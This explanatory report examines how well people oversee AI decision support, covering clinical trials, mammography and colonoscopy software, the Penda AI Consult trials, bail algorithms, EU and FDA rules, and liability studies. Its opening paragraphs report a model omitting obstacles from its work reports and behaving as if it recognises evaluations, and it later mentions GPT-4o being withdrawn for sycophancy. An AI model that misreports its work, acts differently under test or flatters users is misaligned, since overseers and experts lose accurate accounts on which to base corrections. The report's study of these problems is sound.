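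According to the system card's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. A model can therefore become more capable without reporting its own work better. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, according to the same summary. If it behaves differently when it recognises a test, tests could underestimate how often it leaves obstacles out of its reports in ordinary use.

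An organisation can catch some of these omissions without relying on the agent's honesty. The lawyer could use ordinary software to list the files the agent opened and compare the list with the 20 contracts. The list would not show whether the agent read past a file's first page, so the lawyer would also have to ask for a reference to the relevant clause in each contract.

### Recommending an answer or criticising a plan

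An assistant can also wait for the expert's plan and look for faults in it. *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1999) tested rule-based software that monitored laboratory technologists as they identified antibodies in patients' blood and objected when they seemed to make a mistake. The technologists made far fewer errors with the criticism than without it, but the study does not show whether giving them the software's answer would have worked as well.

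*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a middle option, in which the software would give no recommendation but would present evidence for and against whichever options the expert was considering. An expert who favoured a diagnosis of pneumonia would see the evidence against it as well as the evidence for it.

When an assistant only criticises an expert's plan, the expert still does the work, which should help preserve skill, and has no answer to copy. But the expert must still judge whether each objection is right. Suppose that doctors' plans are right in 850 of 1,000 cases, and that an assistant objects to 60% of the wrong plans and 10% of the right ones. It will make 90 valid objections and 85 mistaken ones, and it will miss the other 60 wrong plans. Doctors who accept every objection will abandon almost as many good plans as bad ones, and doctors who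 come to expect false alarms will dismiss valid objections.

Criticism may also come too late to help. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming their own hypotheses, but had little effect afterwards. An assistant that tends to agree with doctors will also be a poor critic of their plans. Telling it to find faults might counter this, but could also make it invent some.

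There is little direct evidence on whether LLMs help experts more by only criticising their judgement or by also giving an answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 could criticise doctors' diagnoses but also gave its own, so the result cannot isolate the effect of the criticism. To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would have to give two groups the same LLM and cases, but show the LLM's answer to only one group.

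### What developers ask of their models

The two largest American AI developers have published rules that cover much of this conduct. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome, to point out when a plan seems mistaken but leave the decision to the user, and to be honest about what it did and didn't do.

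The constitution's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, whereas someone who wants to improve their skills needs a different kind of help. The test works well when the person's choice affects only themselves. A busy radiologist might sincerely endorse relying on Claude for routine scans, but the hospital and its patients also have an interest in whether that radiologist can still find what Claude misses.

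OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models to express uncertainty where it matters and not to be sycophantic. It ranks answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking suits expert reviewers because confident errors are the hardest for them to catch. But the model still has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, and the reviewer still has to interpret the hedge correctly.

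Publishing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy in February 2025, but that April OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

There is little evidence that experts would decide better if models followed these rules. The experiments on expressed confidence tested members of the public and had mixed results, and the tests of sycophancy did not measure doctors' decisions. Researchers could test this by giving clinicians the same right and wrong answers from an LLM and varying only its wording or how readily it disagrees. They would need to count the correct answers that clinicians wrongly override as well as the errors they catch.

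## Whether better decisions lead to better outcomes

Most of the trials described so far scored experts' answers. Patients benefit only if experts also act on good advice in ordinary work and the changed decisions affect patients' health. MASAI, which counted interval cancers, is one of the few trials that measured this.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

An older kind of mammography software did well in early tests but failed to help in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration approved this software, called computer-aided detection, in 1998. It marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to judge. The early tests were laboratory studies of how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. In 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, began paying more for it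 in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Fenton and colleagues studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection software between 1998 and 2002. When radiologists used it, they recalled 32% more women and 20% more women had biopsies, but early detection did not clearly improve, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, NEJM Clinician reports. Fenton and colleagues estimated that for each additional woman diagnosed because of the software, 156 women were recalled needlessly and 14 had needless biopsies.

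Those radiologists were new to the software, and most mammograms were still on film. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009.

| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
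| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Of these, non-invasive | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The result was the same when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with the software, so inexperience does not explain it. The only gain was in non-invasive cancers, some of which would never have become dangerous. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. Radiologists may also have used the software more for difficult mammograms.

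One explanation is that nearly all the marks were false. Even if the software raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, it would reveal about one extra cancer per 1,000 women while producing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists who dismiss false marks all day can easily dismiss a correct one too. Lehman and colleagues also cite evidence that radiologists were more likely to overlook a visible lesion if the software had not marked it. Laboratory tests that counted only how many cancers the software marked could not reveal either problem. By 2015 American insurers were paying more than $400 million a year for the software. Today's mammography AI is much better, as the Swedish and German studies suggest.

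### AI Consult in Kenya

Two studies of an LLM-based assistant in Kenya measured its effects on both clinicians' notes and patients' recovery. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of training instead of a medical degree. Its assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes in the background each time they finish a key part of the record. It shows a green tick for no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge the red pop-up before continuing, but does not have to follow its advice.

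Researchers from Penda and OpenAI compared clinical officers who had an AI assistant with those who did not, across 39,849 visits (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

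The published figures imply that physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits conducted without AI, and a treatment error in more than half. Yet fewer than one patient in 20 reported not feeling better. Most of these errors evidently did not stop patients from recovering, at least in the short term.

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a trial that randomly assigned clinical officers, rather than patients, to work with or without AI Consult. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failure meant that, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

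| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Admission to hospital or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

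These ratings may overstate the improvement in care, because officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into the record. Measures of specific decisions showed no clear gain. Among patients with a fever, for example, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% with AI Consult and 79% without it. But these comparisons involved too few patients to rule out a worthwhile effect.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

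The raw counts show slightly more treatment failures with AI Consult. But the trial's main analysis, which adjusts for the clinic and the officer, estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with AI Consult as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The most likely reason is that the clinics contributed different shares of patients to the two groups. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, a group with a larger share of patients from those clinics can have a higher failure rate even if AI helps.

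| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 20 of 2,500 (0.8%) | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 5,000 (2.0%) | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) |

AI reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but it looks slightly harmful when the figures are combined. Adjusting for the clinic mostly removes this distortion because it compares officers at the same clinic. Adjusting for the officer also prevents a few busy officers with unusual results from dominating the comparison.

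The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is too imprecise to show that AI Consult helped. Its confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate an effect between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

News reports on the trial used different figures. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, while Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The second report does not mention that the AI group had more failures before adjustment.

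### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The physicians' panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that AI Consult gave with a red alert. It rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified.

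Bad advice can't explain most of the 716 unjustified decisions. Only 82 pieces of advice fell short of "mostly safe and appropriate", so officers had good advice in at least 634 of those decisions. Even if the panel had judged every decision that fully followed the advice unjustified, there would still be at least 439 unjustified decisions in which an officer had good advice and did not fully follow it.

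Outright refusal doesn't explain most of the unjustified decisions either. Officers rejected the advice completely in 232 cases, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. For instance, an officer might add a missing temperature to the record but keep an unnecessary antibiotic.

Much of the potential benefit therefore seems to have been lost because officers did not use the good advice in the alerts. This is under-reliance, whereas sceptics of oversight expect people to rubber-stamp the advice they get. A more accurate model would not by itself solve this problem.

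The panel may have judged the officers too harshly. It worked from records, which may not mention that a patient could not afford a test or refused a treatment. Some alerts also concerned gaps in the notes, such as missing vital signs, and ignoring these would not always harm the patient. The review can't show how many treatment failures the officers would have prevented by following every good alert.

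Penda's experience before the trial suggests why officers resist advice. Korom and colleagues report that when alerts appeared only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the officer had often already explained the plan and was uncomfortable taking it back. Penda therefore made the alerts appear earlier. In the 2025 study, the assistant's effect grew after managers began encouraging officers to use it, whereas there were no added incentives or enforcement in the 2026 trial. Encouragement might have increased the benefit in that trial, but it could also have made officers follow the few unsafe recommendations more often.

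### Colonoscopy software in ordinary use

Doctors who follow good advice may still not get better results. Randomised trials have shown that AI can significantly raise the adenoma detection rate, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happens in everyday work. For three months, doctors at Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit could switch on the software when they wished. They had basic training and used it in 97% of eligible colonoscopies.

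The study compared 619 screening and follow-up colonoscopies by 24 doctors during those months with 619 by the same doctors beforehand. The doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with the software and 41.8% without it. The trial was not randomised, but the researchers also tracked five Stanford units that did not have the software. After they accounted for changes at those units and differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 1.14 times as high with the software (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.56). These results show no clear benefit but don't rule out a moderate one.

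Ladabaum and colleagues suggest that doctors may have dismissed correct marks or ignored growths that the software did not mark. They are most concerned that doctors may have examined the bowel less thoroughly because they felt the software would protect them. The software can only mark growths that the camera shows. In the randomised trials, by contrast, doctors knew what the researchers hoped to find and may have looked more carefully when the software was on.

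Distrust of the software does not seem to be the explanation. *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* (Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that 22 of the 24 doctors answered before they learned the trial's results. Most were enthusiastic about AI and trusted the software to detect growths on the screen, but only two thought it had found a meaningful number that they had missed. After learning the results, 62% of those who answered a second survey agreed that the software might not have found many extra growths.

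The Stanford doctors already found many adenomas, which may have left the software little to add, but even those with the lowest detection rates did not improve substantially. Some randomised trials have also found little benefit. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ten experienced doctors found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with AI and 32.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

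Finding more adenomas does not always improve health. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI with 1,356 people. Detection rose significantly only in one exploratory subgroup, people whose stool test had been positive. Most of the extra adenomas were tiny, but they led to more intensive follow-up. The patients may gain some protection from cancer, or they may only undergo more colonoscopies.

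### Pretrial decisions and faster diagnoses

Courts have produced less experimental evidence than clinics. The studies of judges in Virginia and elsewhere were observational, but in one field experiment researchers randomised whether a judge received an algorithm's risk assessment before deciding on a defendant's release. Imai and colleagues (2023) found that providing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used the same experiment to compare the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm and the algorithm alone. They found that the algorithm's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail. Because of the randomisation, the experiment is stronger evidence about the effect of showing the scores than an observational comparison of different defendants, but one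 judge's response is weak evidence of how others would react.

AI can also be useful without improving decisions if it makes them faster. Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based assistant, has been approved for medical use in the European Union since March 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial in which Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written rheumatology cases with or without Prof. Valmed. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

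| | With Prof. Valmed | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant. Physicians in the AI group were right in only 22% of cases before they consulted Prof. Valmed, so it seems to have helped them about as much as looking things up helped the other physicians, but in less than half the time. Prof. Valmed alone was also right in 33.3% of cases.

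Saving almost two minutes per case could let a doctor see more patients or listen to them longer. But the AI group's average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, far above its accuracy, and the researchers saw signs of substantial over-reliance on the AI. A doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis may not order the test that would correct it. The trial used only three written cases, all of unusual diseases, so it can't show whether the time saved would help patients more than the misplaced confidence would harm them.

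### Rare outcomes and harmless errors

Decision support prevents only some errors, and only some of those would have harmed the patient, so its effect on outcomes is smaller than its effect on errors. Suppose officers make diagnostic errors in 345 of 1,000 visits, roughly the rate implied by the 2025 Penda study, and AI prevents 16% of them, or about 55. If one in 20 of those 55 errors would have caused treatment failure within two weeks, about three patients avoid it, and the failure rate falls from 2.0% to about 1.7%.

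A trial needs a very large number of patients to detect so small a change. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the approximate number is:

patients per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with AI. Agweyu and colleagues assumed they needed 1.5 times as many patients because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results. The totals below cover both groups and include that adjustment, but no allowance for patients who drop out.

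| Failure rate without AI | Failure rate with AI | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | about 7,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.6% | about 52,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.8% | about 220,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Expecting the rate to halve was optimistic, because some patients get worse whatever the clinician does. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

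Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham article that many errors do no lasting harm because the illness goes away by itself. Mistaking a cold for a mild throat infection may make no difference to how the patient feels two weeks later, although it can lead to a needless antibiotic.

Other errors cause harm too late for a short trial to record. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted Njeri to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. The alert may have greatly changed the boy's life, but a 14-day count of treatment failures might well have missed that benefit. A larger trial with the same follow-up period would not solve this problem.

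Researchers could instead study patients at higher risk, follow them for longer or choose a condition for which the right treatment quickly affects health. Each choice makes an effect easier to find but limits how widely the result applies. For instance, a benefit for patients with suspected sepsis would not show that the same assistant helps people with coughs and rashes.

### Effects that change with use

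The effect of decision support can also change as people get used to it. They may start to approve its advice without checking, tire of its alerts, or learn when to trust it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reports a review of 274 randomised trials, of which only 51 dealt with such changes.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring four effects. Suppose that researchers test four groups of doctors on the same day, six months into a trial.

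| Doctors' experience | Accuracy that day |
|---|---|
| Never had AI | 80% |
| Have AI for the first time | 86% |
| Have had AI for six months | 83% |
| Had AI for six months, but not today | 78% |

The immediate effect of AI is a gain of six points. The habituation effect, which comes from repeated use, is a loss of three. Together they give the global effect, a gain of three points for doctors who always have AI over those who never do. The skilling effect, the difference between doctors who have just lost AI and those who never had it, is a loss of two points here. Researchers studying deskilling among endoscopists try to measure the skilling effect.

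A trial that gives each doctor AI for a random half of their cases can misestimate the global effect. In this example, if half the exposure produces half the habituation and half the loss of skill, the doctors will be 84.5% accurate with AI and 79% accurate without it. The trial would show a gain of 5.5 points, almost twice the true gain of three. The pretrial experiment faced a similar risk because the same judge decided cases with and without the algorithm. Imai and colleagues found no evidence that seeing the algorithm's output in one case affected the judge's decisions in later ones, but they said their test might have been too weak to detect such an effect.

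Wang and Baiocchi recommend a trial in which some people always have AI, some never have it, some start at different times and others stop at different times. Researchers can then estimate all four effects. But fewer people contribute to each comparison, so the trial needs more participants to be equally precise. The method also assumes that the software stays the same during the trial, which may be unrealistic for an LLM that its developer keeps updating.

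Earlier use of the assistant may also have affected the Penda trial. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which officers with AI Consult initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they learned to avoid some errors. Penda had offered an earlier version of the assistant since February 2024, so some officers in the 2026 control group had probably used some version of it before. If they still remembered what they had learned from it, the trial would underestimate how much AI Consult could help at a clinic that had never used it.

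## What law and liability ask of the human reviewer

Many laws require a person to check a machine's output, regardless of what trials have found about how well people do it. AHRQ describes the clinician who reviews AI output as "the final filter". Lawmakers who rely on such a filter make assumptions about how reviewers behave, and some fit the evidence better than others.

### The EU AI Act and automation bias

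Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*). The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. A few days earlier, the AI Omnibus amendment postponed this to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

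Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act does not hold those who control the causes of this bias responsible for it. The supplier has to make reviewers aware of the bias, but the hospital or agency that uses the system decides how many cases reviewers handle and how long they have for each.

Awareness alone seems to help only partly. Teaching students about automation errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors in Skitka's flight simulator, and planted errors still misled some of the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

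Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they will stop three-quarters. They will probably stop fewer, because faces that look alike to one person are likely to look alike to another. The Act allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider a second check disproportionate, although a false match could do great harm in these areas.

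### When the FDA expects a clinician to check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which clinical software to regulate partly by whether clinicians can review its recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) explains the four conditions that software for clinicians must meet to avoid being classed as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information such as test results and guidelines, and it must support the clinician's judgement, not replace it. The developer must also intend clinicians to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

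The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by explaining in plain language how the software works, what data it draws on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient information. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its recommendations. So while the FDA does not intend to regulate certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, it does regulate software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not settled which decisions count as time-critical.

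The FDA is probably right that people rely more on a machine when they are in a hurry. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues moved slightly further towards the AI's estimates when they worked against a countdown. But people who have time do not always use it to check, as with the physicians in the Pakistani trial, who had more than 12 minutes per case. General information about the software may not help much, because a reviewer who knows that it was right in 90% of past cases still does not know whether it is right about this patient.

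The guidance also treats a list of options as less directive than a single answer, and tolerates a single answer only when no other is clinically appropriate. But Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice far more often when it listed five diagnoses than when it gave one.

### Does any rule require a measured catch rate?

Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance requires anyone to measure what share of a machine's errors its reviewers catch. Article 14 gives reviewers the power to override the system, but they can only override errors they notice. A court or regulator could interpret the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system as requiring evidence that they do. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act should draw on research into automation bias, and such standards could include a test of how well reviewers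 catch errors.

The FDA's guidance mentions usability testing only as something developers may need to do "in some cases". The condition about independent review concerns what the developer intends, so software could meet it even if most clinicians never looked at the reasons for a recommendation.

Software that the FDA regulates as a device can face a harder test. Makers of software that reads scans often submit studies of how well radiologists perform with and without it. These studies measure the accuracy of radiologist and software together, usually on selected scans, so a hospital still does not know how many of the software's errors its own staff will catch. The hospital could find out by planting known errors, but neither set of rules requires it to.

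### When a score counts as the decision

Under European data protection law, a decision's legality can depend on whether a person really made it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. Exceptions include decisions to which the person has explicitly consented, but that person can still ask for a human to intervene.

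In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

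The judgment fits the evidence about reviewers better than a rule that only requires a signature, because it is based on how much the score determines the result. But it is hard to tell from the results whether a person is reviewing properly. An employee who follows an accurate score in 98% of cases may be checking every case and finding few mistakes, or may be checking none. A lender could also make its staff look more independent by encouraging them to override the score more often, but their decisions would get worse if they couldn't tell which scores were wrong.

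### Claims rejected in about a second

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims for procedures that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed off the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

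At that speed, reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute per claim. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna needed the signatures even though the doctors contributed almost nothing to the decisions.

Cigna disputed the reporting. It said the software was not AI, that it sped up payment for common and mostly inexpensive procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review came after treatment. Patients could still have to pay for that treatment themselves.

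Automation bias can't explain the Cigna case, because nobody can weigh evidence in 1.2 seconds. Making the doctors aware of the bias, as Article 14 of the AI Act would require, would have achieved nothing unless Cigna had also given them time to read the files. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities are more useful here, because they count a person as involved only if that person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data. A European insurer that handled claims as Cigna did would probably be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

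Regulators could detect review this superficial by checking how long each decision takes. They would have more trouble detecting a doctor who keeps every file open for a minute and approves the software's answer regardless.

### Jurors and a missed brain bleed

Experts may also worry about being blamed if they disagree with a machine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions an AI had found the problem, in some it had also missed it, and in others there was no AI. The table shows how many jurors held the radiologist liable, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* by AZmed, a company that sells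 AI for radiology.

| What the radiologist missed | AI had found it | AI had missed it too |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Bernstein told Brown University that a radiologist who misses something the AI found could be worse off legally than one who misses it without AI.

The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, since a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning had an extra chance to avoid the mistake. But how careless the dismissal is depends on how many of the AI's warnings are false. When jurors learned that half were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. In screening, the proportion of false warnings can be much higher. In the MASAI trial, radiologists found cancer in only about 7% of the women given the software's top score.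 A jury that did not know this could badly misjudge a radiologist who dismissed one of those scores.

The order of work also affected how jurors assigned blame. In a 2026 follow-up, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible brain damage (Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes the design). When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result available, nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

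Reading a scan twice takes longer, and the radiologist in this scenario missed the bleed both times. A hospital could therefore require two readings to protect itself from lawsuits without knowing whether they help patients. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing GPT-4's answer did no better than doctors who saw it first. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI also misses the problem.

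The experiments measured how people judge written cases, not how radiologists behave. Real jurors hear from expert witnesses and discuss the evidence together, and many malpractice claims never reach a jury.

### How blame can push experts either way

If radiologists expect real juries to react similarly, they have a reason to defer to the AI's warnings. Suppose a radiologist is 98% sure that each of 50 warnings is false. On average, one of those patients has the disease. Further tests for everyone would find that patient and put the other 49 through a needless procedure. For some diseases, a hospital could reasonably decide against testing them all. But a radiologist who dismisses all 50 warnings may be sued by the patient who was ill, with the AI's correct warning as evidence. If everyone were tested instead, the other 49 would be unlikely to sue over an unnecessary test.

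Fear of blame can also make people override good advice. The less skilled bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues detained more low-risk defendants after a released defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime. They may have feared being blamed for the next such crime, or they may have overestimated the danger.

Doctors have a similar reason to reject unusual advice, because malpractice law generally judges them by what competent colleagues would have done. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this with mock jurors in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Accepting an AI's advice to give standard care reduced doctors' risk of liability, but rejecting its advice to give non-standard care did not protect them in the same way. Doctors who override unusual advice for fear of being sued may therefore gain less protection than they expect.

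The threat of punishment does not reliably make people check. Lawyers have kept filing invented citations even after courts fined others for it. Punishment also falls mostly on the reviewer, who may have had no say in the choice of system or the workload. Green gives this as one objection to relying on human oversight.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Reviewers can also fail because their information is no better than the machine's. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. The research group Airwars identified 157 dead, 123 of them children, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence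 and helps the military plan strikes.

The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, according to O'Connor. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold them until after the US midterm elections on 3 November. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the military had reduced the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

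The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people rather than AI. Satellite images showed that the school had gained new walls and its own entrance, separating it from a military site. But Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, describes how the military missed an analyst's note about the site.

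The EU's AI Act does not cover purely military systems, and even if it did, its safeguards would have done little to help reviewers who saw only the outdated record. They could have known about automation bias and been free to reject the target, with no sign that they should. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County could make up for some faulty risk scores because they had their own information about the families. If the reviewers in the Minab case received warnings and ignored them, the failure looks more like over-reliance or haste. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't establish which happened or how much the software contributed.
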